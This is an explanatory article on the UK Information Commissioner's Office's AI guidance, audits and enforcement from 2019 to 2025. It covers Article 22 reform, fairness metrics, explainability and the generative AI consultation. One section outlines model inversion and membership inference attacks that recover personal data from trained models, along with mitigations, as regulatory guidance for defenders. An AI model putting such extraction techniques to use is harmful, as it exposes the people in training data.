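# The UK Information Commissioner's Office and AI: guidance, audits and enforcement, 2019–2025

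## The ICO's powers and its role in UK AI regulation

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was the United Kingdom's data protection regulator throughout 2019–2025. It was a public body independent of government, and it supervised companies, charities and public authorities, from app developers to police forces. The main law it enforced was the UK GDPR, the version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation that the UK kept when it left the EU. The UK GDPR applies alongside the Data Protection Act 2018. In September 2026, the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions.

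Neither of those laws is about artificial intelligence. But most AI systems use information about people at some stage, and the UK has no general AI statute, so questions that might go to a dedicated AI regulator in another country have tended to go to the ICO. Simon, Levi and colleagues (2024) called the ICO potentially "a de facto AI regulator" in *The UK ICO Publishes Its Strategy on AI Governance*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden.

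### How data protection law applies to AI

Data protection law governs the processing of personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Processing includes collecting, storing, analysing and deleting data. The law applies whatever tool is used, and Burges Salmon's *Regulating AI* describes it as technology-neutral.

AI therefore comes under data protection law at two points, when a model is trained and when it is used. A developer who trains a model on photographs, posts or medical records is processing the personal data of the people in them, even if no user asks the model about those people. An organisation or person who uses the system to rank job applicants or estimate a customer's age from a face is also processing personal data, and the resulting score is usually personal data too, because it is about someone. A model that forecasts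 rainfall from satellite readings is largely outside the ICO's remit, however powerful it is.

Duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor acts on the controller's instructions and has lighter duties. If an employer buys a tool that screens CVs, the employer is the controller, and the supplier is a processor as long as it only runs the tool on the employer's behalf. If the supplier also keeps the CVs to improve its product, it becomes a controller for that use because the purpose is its own. AI products often involve several companies, so working out which role each one holds can take effort.

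A controller needs a lawful basis, such as consent or legitimate interests, for everything it does with personal data. AI companies often prefer legitimate interests because it does not require asking anyone for permission. To rely on it, a controller needs a legitimate purpose, must show that the processing is necessary for that purpose, and must balance its interests against the rights of the people concerned. Special category data, such as health, ethnicity or biometric data used to identify someone, needs a further justification. Before any high-risk processing, the controller must also write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which documents the risks and the measures against them. If it cannot sufficiently reduce a high risk, it must consult the ICO before going ahead.

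Until February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR barred organisations from making decisions with "legal or similarly significant" effects on a person by automated means alone, with a few exceptions such as explicit consent. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) singled it out as a particularly important safeguard for AI. Article 22 applied if a bank let software refuse a loan with nobody looking at the application, but not if staff weighed the software's score against the rest of the file before deciding. Whether it applied depended largely on how much real influence a person had on the decision, since an employee who approves every recommendation unread has none.

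### The regulator's tools

The ICO's mildest power is to give non-binding advice, which it offers to developers through an innovation service. Guidance is a step stronger and sets out how the ICO interprets the law. An organisation that departs from guidance does not automatically break the law, but it will need another way to show that it complies. A statutory code of practice carries more weight because legislation requires the ICO to write it and courts must take it into account where relevant. The ICO is now preparing a code on AI that is meant to be statutory.

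The ICO can examine what an organisation does through a consensual audit, an agreed inspection that ends in recommendations, not penalties. According to Simon and colleagues, it picks candidates by looking at reported breaches, complaints, media coverage and similar signs of risk. If an organisation will not cooperate, the ICO can issue compulsory notices requiring information or an inspection.

The ICO can sanction an organisation with a reprimand, an enforcement notice or a fine. A reprimand is a formal finding that the organisation has broken the law, and carries no fine. An enforcement notice orders the organisation to do something or to stop doing it, as when the ICO told Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using facial recognition to monitor staff attendance. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches of the UK GDPR is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover,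 whichever is higher. An AI company may well fear an enforcement notice more than a fine, because it can pay a fine out of revenue and carry on, whereas an order to stop processing can force it to withdraw its product. The ICO cannot award compensation, so a person who wants money for a breach has to bring a civil claim.

### The white paper and the five principles

In March 2023 the UK government decided against creating a separate regulator for AI. In the policy white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), ministers set out five principles and asked existing regulators to apply them within their own fields. They argued that a new cross-sector AI regulator "would introduce complexity and confusion" and would probably conflict with the work of existing expert bodies.

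The principles had no legal force and created no new rights for individuals or routes to redress. Each regulator could therefore act on them only as far as its existing statute allowed, and some had told the government that they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles at all. Ministers expected to give regulators a duty to have "due regard" to the principles when parliamentary time allowed, but said they would drop the idea if monitoring showed that the framework worked without it.

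The ICO already enforced law that contained something close to most of the white paper's five principles and applied to every sector. Whittaker's *ICO Response to UK Government White Paper on AI Regulation* reports that the ICO's reply claimed a "central role in the governance of AI" because personal data so often powers the technology. The reply also corrected the white paper's statement that, where an AI decision significantly affects someone, regulators should consider whether the operator ought to justify it. Computer Weekly's *ICO responds to UK government AI regulation plans* quotes the ICO as saying that where a system uses personal data and Article 22 applies, being able to give a justification is "a requirement", "not a consideration". A firm that read only the white paper could have thought this legal duty was optional.

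In February 2024 ministers wrote to regulators asking how they were applying the principles, and the government collected thirteen replies in *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024). In its reply, published on 30 April as *Regulating AI: The ICO's strategic approach*, the ICO matched each of the five principles to data protection law. The table follows the summary in Stephenson Harwood's *AI update*.

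| White paper principle | Counterpart in data protection law |
|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | The security principle: protect data against unauthorised access or processing, accidental loss, destruction or damage |
| Appropriate transparency and explainability | The transparency principle: be open about who is using data, how and why; explain the logic of solely automated decisions with significant effects |
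| Fairness | The fairness principle: use data in ways people would reasonably expect and without unjustified adverse effects on them |
| Accountability and governance | The accountability principle: take responsibility for compliance according to one's role as controller, joint controller or processor, and demonstrate it, for example with a DPIA |
| Contestability and redress | No matching principle, but individual rights to see one's data and to challenge solely automated decisions |

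The match is good in the middle of the table and weaker at the top and bottom. Data protection law requires personal data to be kept secure, whereas the white paper's first principle also covers physical safety. The operator of a warehouse robot that injures a worker may have handled all personal data properly. At the bottom of the table, a right to see one's data helps a person dispute a decision but does not by itself overturn it.

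Conversely, Taylor Wessing's *The UK government's plans for regulating AI* lists three data protection principles that are missing from the government's five: data minimisation (collecting no more than is needed), purpose limitation (not reusing data for something incompatible with the original purpose) and storage limitation (not keeping data longer than necessary). These are the most likely to cause problems for a company that gathers as much data as it can to train a general-purpose model. Such a company could comply fully with the white paper and still break the law that the ICO enforces.

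### The dispute over relying on existing regulators

The ICO supported this arrangement. *ICO Sets Out Strategic Approach To AI* (Given, 2024) quotes its view that AI risks call for properly funded regulators with the power to hold organisations to account, rather than "new, extensive, cross-cutting legislation". According to Sidley's *ICO Publishes Its Strategic Approach to Regulating AI*, the ICO dated its work on AI back more than a decade and cited a 2014 report on big data and machine learning. It also claimed a remit along the whole AI supply chain wherever personal data is involved. This remit is an advantage because data protection law already applies when a developer is gathering training data, whereas many regulators become involved only when someone sells or uses a technology.

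The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, argued against this view in July 2023. It pointed to large parts of the economy with no overall regulator, including recruitment and employment, much of policing and education, benefits administration, and retail. In those areas, the law that applies to an AI system before it causes harm is mostly the UK GDPR and the Equality Act 2010, which leaves regulation to the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission.

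The institute commissioned the law firm AWO to assess three hypothetical cases. In the first, an employer uses AI to manage shifts. AWO thought it unlikely that a regulator would prevent the harm, because the ICO and the equality commission had limited information, powers and resources. In the second, a lender analyses biometric data in a mortgage application. AWO rated the chance of prevention as medium and redress as practical. In the third, a chatbot advises benefits claimants on behalf of the Department for Work and Pensions. AWO considered prevention "very unlikely" because it depended on the ICO alone, and the ICO took a light-touch approach to public bodies. AWO also wrote that the ICO and the equality commission "have not always made full use of the powers they have", a problem that more money would not solve.

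These are lawyers' judgements about hypothetical cases, and AWO assumed that Parliament would pass a data protection bill it was then considering, but the bill lapsed. The comparison is still useful. Data protection law applied in all three cases, but only the mortgage applicant also had the Financial Conduct Authority, which has strong powers over a single sector, and a free ombudsman who could settle the complaint. If AWO is right, data protection law provides a minimum level of AI regulation, which is rather weak where nothing else adds to it.

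As Given notes, the ICO accepted that many AI risks fall outside data protection law, and gave national security and election integrity as examples. The government offered £10 million to build up regulators' AI capabilities. Split equally among the thirteen regulators that replied to ministers, that would have been less than £800,000 each.

Businesses had a different complaint. Simon and colleagues observed that companies were struggling with transparency, purpose limitation and the lawful grounds for using personal data in AI, and that the 2024 strategy gave them no specific answers. Ministers had warned in the white paper that a regulator might stretch its remit to fill perceived gaps and so add to the confusion. They named no regulator, but the ICO is an obvious candidate because it has powers in every sector and claims a central role. Given AWO's findings, I put more weight on the opposite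 danger, that everyone assumes the ICO is dealing with a problem it has neither the staff nor the legal basis to handle.

### Cooperation between regulators, and the sandbox

The government relied mainly on coordination between regulators to address the gaps, much of it through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Its members are the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority. In 2022 the forum published a paper on the benefits and harms of algorithms and another on how auditors, including independent ones, might inspect them. In 2024 it launched the AI and Digital Hub, a government-backed pilot that advised innovators whose questions fell within more than one member's remit. The ICO also runs a broader, less formal group, the Regulators and AI Working Group, which it founded in 2019.

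This coordination can spare companies contradictory answers from regulators, but it gives the regulators no new powers. The forum does not enforce anything itself, and each member still acts under its own statute. The help also goes mostly to businesses. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that businesses were getting a joint advisory service while people harmed by AI had no equivalent, and proposed an AI ombudsman to provide one.

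The ICO's Regulatory Sandbox offers more hands-on advice. Organisations with products that raise difficult data protection questions develop them in a controlled setting with the regulator's help, while the ICO learns how the technology works. When the government proposed a sandbox for AI in 2023, the ICO drew on this experience to recommend a broader scheme. Taylor Wessing reports that the ICO wanted it to cover all digital innovation, keep pace with development cycles, and serve any business seeking clarity about the law instead of a handful wanting authorisation before launch.

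Businesses in the ICO's existing sandbox must still comply with the law. In 2025 the ICO proposed an "experimentation regime", under which a business could obtain a time-limited exemption from specific requirements to test an idea. By February 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the ICO had secured funding for design and feasibility work and planned a citizens' jury to assess what the public would accept. Real-world testing would still require a change in legislation.

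### The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

Parliament did change the underlying law in the meantime, through the Data (Use and Access) Act, which received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025. The Act is a data protection reform, not an AI statute, but it changed the main rule on automated decisions, gave the ICO new powers, and replaced the ICO as a body.

The Act replaces the old Article 22 on automated decisions with four new articles, 22A to 22D. The old rule was a prohibition with exceptions. Under the new articles, an organisation may make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement on almost any lawful basis, provided it tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that rely on special category data.

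In the earlier loan example, the bank previously had to qualify for an exception before it could automate the refusal. Now it can automate first, and the applicant must object afterwards. The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised a similar change in the lapsed 2023 bill for reducing protection in practice, and that criticism still applies, at least for people who do not know they can complain or do not have time to. The counter-argument is that the old exceptions were narrow enough to discourage harmless automation, and that a right to human review is worth more to most people than a prohibition they have never heard of. Which view proves right depends on how many people use the new safeguards.

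The new powers should make it easier for the ICO to examine how an AI system works. A power to require documents came into force on 19 August 2025 (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Others followed on 5 February 2026, including powers to compel witnesses to attend interviews and to request technical reports (ICO, *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)*, 2026). These two powers could be valuable where only the engineers who built a model understand it. According to the same statement, fines under the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations, which cover cookies and marketing messages, can now reach £17.5 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, in line with the UK GDPR.

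The change to the ICO's constitution took longer. The ICO had been a corporation sole, a legal form in which one office-holder, the Information Commissioner, held all the powers. UK government (2025) regulations brought the legal framework for a new body into force on 20 August 2025, but ministers still had to appoint a board. Civil Service World's *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs* (2026) reported the choice of seven non-executive directors only in July 2026. The ICO's functions passed to the Information Commission, which has executive and non-executive members, on 30 September 2026 (Telecompaper, *UK data regulator transitions to new governance, opens new Manchester HQ*). The Commission kept the ICO's existing powers.

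The main data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the UK government's *Data Use and Access Act 2025* commencement plan. A duty on organisations to have a complaints procedure was due to follow on 19 June. The ICO's *Artificial intelligence* guidance page now describes all the Act's data protection provisions as in force. The old Article 22 was therefore in force for almost all of the ICO's work from 2019 to 2025.

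On 5 June 2025, two weeks before Royal Assent, the ICO launched an AI and biometrics strategy. The ICO's *People must trust their information is protected in the age of AI* (2025) sets out the strategy's aims. The regulator would examine automated decisions in recruitment, and it would work with early adopters in central government, including the Department for Work and Pensions. It would audit police use of facial recognition, set expectations for developers who train foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build applications) on personal data, and write the statutory code. It would also monitor emerging risks such as agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

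The Ada Lovelace Institute had listed recruitment, benefits and policing as poorly covered areas two years earlier, so the ICO was at least directing resources to some of the areas where other regulators did least. It did not always use its full powers there. The ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) describes its recruitment work as engaging with employers "on a voluntary basis". The report on agentic AI came out in January 2026, and in May the ICO (2026) promised dedicated guidance on the subject and a new AI strategy for the year ahead.

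## Written guidance on auditing, explaining and assessing AI

### The auditing framework

The ICO's first large AI project in this period was to develop a method for auditing AI systems. Simon McDougall (2019), then the ICO's executive director for technology policy and innovation, announced it in March 2019 in *A call for participation*. He wanted a "solid methodology" for checking AI applications, and he asked data scientists, app developers and companies for their views at the outset. Reuben Binns, the ICO's first postdoctoral research fellow in AI, led the team.

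Shortly afterwards Binns and Gallo (2019), in *An overview of the Auditing Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, divided the framework into two components. The first was governance and accountability, meaning the measures an organisation must have in place to comply with the law. The second was risks specific to AI. The team worked through these risks on a public blog, describing a problem in each post, suggesting controls and asking for comments. By October it had published eleven posts, on subjects ranging from human review of automated decisions to attacks that extract personal data from a model.

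McDougall closed the series with *AI Auditing Framework Call for Input*, in which he took issue with organisations that claimed to have no appetite for data protection risk. Companies using AI often have to choose between requirements such as accuracy and fairness, so a company with zero tolerance for risk might be unable to use AI at all. He wanted companies to decide which risks they could accept and to explain their choices in DPIAs.

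In February 2020 the ICO published its draft *Guidance on the AI auditing framework* for consultation. The framework's two outputs were this guidance and a set of tools and procedures for the ICO's own investigators and auditors. The ICO wrote the guidance for compliance staff and engineers in organisations that use AI, and its own auditors would also use it.

Part one of the guidance covers accountability, including DPIAs and the roles of controllers and processors. Part two covers lawfulness, fairness and transparency. Part three covers security and data minimisation, and part four covers individual rights, including rights over automated decisions.

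Tables in the guidance pair each risk with three kinds of control. Preventative controls make a problem less likely, detective controls reveal it, and corrective controls repair it. For the risk that a system discriminates, the ICO suggested testing the system before launch and keeping the results (preventative), monitoring it with a suitable measure of fairness (detective), and adding data about an under-represented group or retraining the model (corrective). An auditor can then check a broad duty like fairness by asking for the test results and monitoring reports, although a company can have all the right paperwork and still run an unfair model.

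### Trade-offs between accuracy, privacy and fairness

In the draft, the ICO used "statistical accuracy" to mean how often a system gets the answer right. The term distinguished this from the legal principle of accuracy, which requires personal data to be correct and, where necessary, up to date. A model usually becomes more statistically accurate as its developers train it on data about more people, with more facts about each one. For example, a shop that predicts purchases from past orders might do better if it added its customers' demographic details, but each extra fact also increases the risk to those customers.

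The ICO suggested plotting the possible designs of a system on a graph, with statistical accuracy on one axis and privacy on the other. The best designs form a curve, along which a gain in one means a loss in the other. A manager can see how much a given gain in accuracy would reduce privacy, and can set a minimum for each. If no design meets both minimums, the organisation should look for other data or methods, redefine the problem, or give up on using AI for it. Privacy is difficult to plot because it depends on the amount of data, its sensitivity and the number of people affected, and there is no obvious way to combine these into one number.

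Fairness is harder still because it can be measured in several ways, which the ICO grouped into three approaches. Under anti-classification, a model is fair if it ignores protected characteristics such as sex or race, and sometimes also proxies for them, such as attendance at a single-sex school. Under outcome parity, a model is fair if it gives different groups equal numbers of positive results. The related error parity requires equal numbers of errors for each group. Under equal calibration, a model is fair if its risk scores mean the same thing for every group, so that applicants with a "high chance of repayment" repay equally often in each.

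These approaches can conflict. A hypothetical lender has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 would repay, and 100 from group B, of whom 40 would. A perfect model approves only the applicants who would repay. It makes no errors in either group and its predictions are equally reliable for both, so it satisfies error parity and equal calibration. But it fails outcome parity, because group A gets 60 loans and group B gets 40.

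Suppose the lender now requires 50 approvals in each group. It must then make at least 10 errors in each, refusing people in group A who would have repaid and accepting people in group B who will not. Calibration also fails, because at best all 50 approved applicants in A repay, compared with 40 of the 50 in B. If the model may not use group membership, as anti-classification requires, it can only reach equal approvals through other features. The ICO warned that it might then pick up irrelevant proxies.

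No real lender has a perfect model. Suppose instead that a model sorts applicants into two bands, and that in both groups 80% of the upper band and 30% of the lower band would repay. With the repayment rates above, 60 people from group A and 20 from group B fall into the upper band. If the lender approves only that band, it refuses 12 of the 60 good payers in A (20%) and 24 of the 40 in B (60%). A good payer in B is therefore three times as likely to be refused, even though the model is equally calibrated for both groups.

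The ICO wrote that equal calibration is incompatible with outcome or error parity unless the groups' actual outcomes are equal. A perfect model can have both equal calibration and error parity, but the warning is sound for models that make mistakes. More data or better engineering can reduce mistakes, but somebody still has to choose which kind of fairness matters most. The ICO wanted senior managers to approve that choice and take responsibility for it.

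Checking a model for bias can require sensitive data. An employer who wants to know whether a CV-scoring tool disadvantages members of some religions needs to know the religion of a sample of applicants. The ICO considered that an equality-monitoring provision in the Data Protection Act 2018 could allow this test, though the provision would not let the employer use an applicant's religion to decide on their application.

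### Attacks that recover personal data from a model

A trained model can also leak information about the people in its training data, even if an attacker never sees that data. The ICO described two kinds of attack in the draft.

In a model inversion attack, the attacker knows something about a person in the training data and uses the model to infer more. An early demonstration used a model that predicted the correct dose of an anticoagulant from patients' details, including genetic markers. In a simplified version of the attack, someone who knows a patient's demographic details and dose enters the details with each possible genetic marker in turn, and keeps the marker that brings the predicted dose closest to the actual one.

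The second demonstration involved a facial recognition model that returned a name and a confidence score for each image. Attackers could submit many randomly generated faces and use the scores to reconstruct the face associated with a particular name. The reconstructions were imperfect, but human reviewers matched them to people in the training data with 95% accuracy.

A membership inference attack reveals only whether someone was in the training data. Models often give unusually high confidence scores to examples from their training data, so an attacker can enter a known person's details and check for such a score. The harm depends on who else is in the data. Membership reveals very little if the data covers a cross-section of the population, but it may reveal a diagnosis if the data covers patients with HIV.

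Both attacks exploit overfitting, in which a model reproduces details of particular training examples instead of general patterns. Avoiding overfitting therefore helps, though it does not remove the risk. A developer can also withhold confidence scores, but honest users may need them to judge how far to trust a prediction. If customers use the model through an online service, the developer can limit the number of queries and watch for suspicious ones. This is much harder once a customer has a copy of the model.

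Some older models, such as support vector machines, store part of their training data by design, so the ICO treated handing one over as a transfer of personal data. The ICO later took up the harder question of whether generative models contain personal data.

### Project ExplAIn

The ICO covered explanations to the people affected in a parallel project with The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The government had asked for guidance on this in 2018. The two organisations' *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) describes how they began by consulting the public and industry.

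They commissioned two citizens' juries with a patient safety research centre in Greater Manchester. One jury met in Coventry and the other in Manchester, each for five days in February 2019. Each had 18 members, whom the organisers selected to reflect the English population in gender, age, ethnicity and education, and to hold a range of views on automated decisions. Jurors heard one expert argue for accuracy and another for explanations. They then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, shortlisting job applicants, matching kidneys to patients, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. For each, they chose between three imaginary systems:

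- 75% accurate, with a full explanation
- 85% accurate, with a partial explanation
- 95% accurate, with no explanation

In the two healthcare cases, most jurors chose the most accurate system. They wanted a quick and correct diagnosis or match, and thought an explanation could come later. In recruitment and criminal justice, they tended to choose one of the other two systems, because an explanation could help someone challenge a decision, improve next time or check for bias. No juror thought every context required an explanation, and only one thought AI decisions needed explaining where a human would not normally explain a decision.

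The ICO and the institute acknowledged that the choice between accuracy and explanation was artificial, since some experts deny that an accurate system must be hard to explain. The ICO wrote in the auditing draft that simpler models often perform well, so the loss of accuracy may be small. The juries therefore showed how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation, not whether they would want one if accuracy stayed the same. A patient who prefers the most accurate stroke system might still want an explanation. The 36 jurors were also too few to measure national opinion, though they had far more time to think than survey respondents do.

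In March 2019 the organisers held three roundtables in London, for data scientists, senior executives, and compliance staff and lawyers. Some executives said that firms blamed technical limits for a lack of explanations when the real obstacles were cost and resources. Participants also worried that too much detail might reveal trade secrets or other people's data, or help someone game the system. They generally thought the jurors' expectations were modest and achievable.

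The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute published the resulting guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, in May 2020. It has four principles: be transparent, be accountable, consider the context, and reflect on the system's impacts. It also describes six types of explanation, which the ICO based on the jurors' responses. The table applies these types to a refused loan.

| Type of explanation | What the applicant would learn |
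|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the refusal, in plain language |
| Responsibility | Who developed and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | What data the lender used, and how |
| Fairness | What the lender did to avoid bias and discrimination |
| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable and secure the system is |
| Impact | How the lender considered the effects on applicants and society |

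An organisation should choose the explanation types that suit the decision and the person, and does not have to give all six at once. A rationale explanation probably requires the most technical work. The lender's engineers must build the system so that they can tell which facts counted most in a particular case. They or their colleagues must then turn the result into a reason the applicant can understand, such as high existing debt relative to income, rather than a page of model weights, and train staff to apply it to that person's circumstances. If the model is too complex to inspect directly, the engineers need a supplementary tool that approximates its reasoning, and they must check that the approximation is faithful enough to rely on.

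The specific legal right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" applied only to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. But the ICO and the institute argued that the general principles of fairness, transparency and accountability required some explanation even when a human took part, such as a bank employee who approved each refusal.

The ICO (2020) received 68 responses to the draft of this guidance, most of them positive. Of the 39 people who answered a question about whether the principles were helpful, 34 said they were. Half of those who answered a question about training staff to interpret a system's outputs were not confident that they could do it, and the ICO expanded that part. It also added advice for organisations that buy AI from others, after respondents complained that the draft mostly assumed in-house development.

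### The July 2020 edition and its critics

The ICO published the final version of the auditing guidance on 30 July 2020 as *Guidance on AI and data protection*. The consultation had drawn 65 responses. In its summary of the consultation, the ICO (2020) said it had dropped the worked example with the graphs, agreeing that the mathematical approach was less helpful than it had thought. It had also replaced "trade-offs" with "competing interests", because a company might otherwise think it could trade away one legal duty to meet another.

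Other changes made the guidance less strict. The draft had required a DPIA for any use of AI with personal data. Respondents objected that the law requires one only where high risk is likely. The ICO accepted this, but maintained that the "vast majority" of such systems would need one and that a company that decided otherwise must record why. The draft had also made developers responsible for ensuring that their customers' use of a model did not expose training data. The final version required them to assess and mitigate that risk, which is more realistic for a developer who cannot see how a customer runs the model.

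The ICO did not accept every argument from respondents. Some said that "faceprints", the numerical descriptions of faces in a recognition system, were not personal data because only one particular model could interpret them. The ICO disagreed, and added that faceprints become special category data when someone uses them to identify a person.

The most common complaint in the survey was vagueness. Twenty respondents called the accountability section too vague, while 22 found its level of detail right. For the section on lawfulness, fairness and transparency, the figures were 20 and 21. McAuley, Koene and Chen (2020), from the University of Nottingham, gave specific examples in *Response to ICO consultation on the draft AI auditing framework guidance*. They wrote that small firms often buy standard AI services and have little influence over the algorithm or training data. Such firms needed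 to know whether the supplier was a controller or a processor, and what to look for when choosing a service. The researchers also thought the guidance's title suggested an audit framework, while the text mostly explained how to comply with the law. They found the examples of risks and controls useful.

The ICO had already written in the draft that many controls depend on context, so it could not give a definitive list. This is convincing for technical measures. Limiting queries, for example, helps protect a model that customers use online but not one they have downloaded. It is less convincing for the division of legal roles, where small firms needed a clearer answer. The ICO did say in the draft that a supplier that trains its own model is likely to be a controller for the training, and may become a joint controller for the predictions if customers have too little influence over how the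 model works. But it put off a fuller treatment to a planned revision of its cloud computing guidance in 2021.

Respondents were also unsure whether the guidance was law or advice, especially as the ICO's own auditors would use it. The ICO clarified that it used "must" for legal obligations and "should" for good practice. Keeping good practice optional leaves room for new techniques, but also lets a company reject the more demanding recommendations and argue about compliance later.

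### The risk toolkit and the 2023 update

By July 2020 the ICO had added a third output to the framework. TIGA (2020), a trade association for the games industry, described it as a toolkit for organisations auditing their own AI systems. The ICO released a beta version of its AI and data protection risk toolkit in 2021 and version 1.0 in 2022. The toolkit is a spreadsheet that covers each stage of an AI system, from design and data collection through training to deployment and monitoring. At each stage the user reads about a risk to individuals, judges how serious it is for their project, and works through suggested steps to reduce it.

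A lender at the testing stage, for instance, might find that its model rejects too many applicants from one group who would repay, record the risk as high and retrain the model before launch. The format is easier to use than a long document, and the completed sheet can feed into a DPIA. Its weakness is that the organisation assesses its own risks, so a lender that never thinks to compare groups will record a low risk.

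In March 2023 the ICO updated its main guidance, partly because businesses had asked for clearer requirements on fairness. According to the *Guidance on AI and data protection*, the ICO reorganised the text around the data protection principles and gave transparency its own chapter, although most of the detail on explanations stayed in the Project ExplAIn guidance. The ICO also added material on the inferences AI systems draw about people and groups.

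In its new fairness chapter, *How do we ensure fairness in AI?*, the ICO stressed that fairness in data protection covers more than discrimination. A lender that secretly scored every customer on their social media posts might treat all groups alike and still act unfairly, because customers would not expect it. Following the ICO's advice on fairness also does not guarantee compliance with the Equality Act.

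An annex covers fairness at each stage of an AI system's life, from defining the problem to retiring the system. This addresses a limitation of the three statistical approaches, which do not test whether the thing being predicted is itself biased. For example, an employer might train a model to find "good employees" using old appraisal scores as the measure. If managers underrated disabled staff, the model can predict the scores equally accurately for every group and still repeat the managers' prejudice. The ICO warned in the annex that its technical approaches were no "silver bullet" and that choosing between them would involve trial and error.

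### Automated decisions and the statutory code

The Data (Use and Access) Act made parts of this guidance out of date, and the ICO placed it under review. The ICO (2026) consulted on new draft guidance about automated decision-making from 31 March to 29 May 2026. Erskine-Fox (2026) notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Act's new rules on these decisions are not retroactive, so the old rules still matter for decisions made before 5 February 2026.

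People who do not know the reasons for an automated decision will struggle to use their right to contest it. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026) reports that the ICO wants organisations to give "decision-specific information about the actual outcome" instead of repeating their privacy notices. For example, a lender would need to tell a refused borrower which aspects of the application influenced the result. This is close to the rationale explanation of 2020, but it is now tied to a specific legal safeguard.

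The draft guidance will feed into the statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare the code, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026). The code's statutory status partly addresses the old objection that the ICO's AI guidance had no legal weight. Both law firms expected the code during 2026. On 2 November, Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) still carried an article on what to expect from it, so the Information Commission had apparently not published the code by then.

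## Generative AI: public consultation and supervision of developers

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video, and developers usually train them on vast amounts of personal data. John Edwards had been Information Commissioner for less than a year when ChatGPT brought such systems to a mass audience in late 2022. In March 2023 Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, to stop processing Italian users' data. The ICO took a milder course. In April it published eight questions for organisations that develop or use generative AI:

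1. What is your lawful basis for processing personal data?
2. Are you a controller, a joint controller or a processor?
3. Have you prepared a DPIA?
4. How will you be transparent with people?
5. How will you reduce security risks?
6. How will you limit unnecessary processing?
7. How will you respond when people exercise their rights?
8. Will you use the system to make solely automated decisions?

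Each question on the list restated an existing duty, so no company could argue that the law did not yet cover its product. A developer that trained on web pages could learn from the list that it needed a lawful basis, but not whether it had one. The ICO began investigating Snap's chatbot My AI the same year, and in January 2024 it opened a public consultation on the harder questions.

### The 2024 consultation

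The ICO released the consultation in five chapters between January and August 2024. In each, it set out its initial analysis and asked for evidence. The ICO (2024) published its response in December, reporting 192 responses from organisations and 22 from members of the public.

| Chapter | Month | Organisations | Public | Survey respondents who agreed with the ICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis for web scraping | January | 77 | 16 | 19 of 31 (61%) |
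| Purpose limitation | February | 46 | 1 | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Accuracy | April | 25 | 1 | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Individual rights | May | 28 | 3 | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Controllership | August | 16 | 1 | 5 of 7 (71%) |

The totals add together the responses to all five chapters, so an organisation that answered several chapters was probably counted several times. The creative industries sent the most responses to each of the first four chapters, including 18 to the chapter on web scraping. Technology firms sent the most to the fifth chapter, with five responses, while the creative industries sent one. The ICO also held roundtables with the creative sector, civil society and technology firms.

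The agreement figures are weak evidence of opinion. They cover only people who filled in the survey form, about a third of respondents, while the rest sent emails. One more favourable answer on individual rights would have raised agreement from 50% to 67%. On accuracy, four of the five who did not agree were unsure. Respondents also chose whether to take part, and those with money at stake or legal exposure had the most reason to respond.

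The arguments in the responses are more useful than the counts, because one respondent with good evidence can show that the regulator is wrong. The ICO revised its view of web scraping in response to such evidence. It learned much less about costs, because few respondents gave details. When asked what the proposals would mean for their organisations, 35 respondents expected both costs and benefits, 15 expected benefits and nine expected costs. The ICO called the balance inconclusive.

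### Web scraping and legitimate interests

Web scraping means using software to copy large numbers of web pages. A scraper that copies forum posts, staff biographies and local news also copies the personal data in them. Many developers told the ICO that they had no interest in this data and processed it only incidentally. The ICO replied that the law applies whether or not developers intend to process the data.

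A developer therefore needs one of the six lawful bases, and the ICO argued that five of them are unlikely to be available. Consent fails because the developer has no relationship with the people whose data it scrapes, and they could not have anticipated this use when they posted. They must also be able to withdraw consent, which is hardly possible if removing their data means retraining the model. Contract fails because these people have no contract with the developer. Legal obligation fails because no law requires the developer to scrape, and vital interests fails because training a model does not protect anyone's life. Public task covers only work that is set out in law or forms part of an official role, and the ICO thought it highly unlikely to apply even to a public sector developer.

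Respondents from the creative industries often preferred consent as the lawful basis for training. The ICO answered that a creator may not be free to refuse a more powerful company, and that consent in data protection is different from permission under copyright law. It also noted that withdrawing consent is technically difficult to act on once a model has learned from a person's data. The same difficulty arises under legitimate interests, the remaining basis, because people can object to that processing.

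The remaining lawful basis is legitimate interests, which has a three-part test. For the purpose part, developers cited commercial interests, benefits to society or both. Several respondents argued that all generative AI is innovative and that innovation is inherently good for society. Civil society groups and the creative industries pointed to people's loss of control over their information. The ICO allowed developers to rely on a commercial or even a trivial interest, but wanted them to state it specifically and provide evidence of the benefits they claimed. A purpose as broad as "innovation" makes the rest of the test difficult, because nobody can judge whether scraping is necessary to achieve it.

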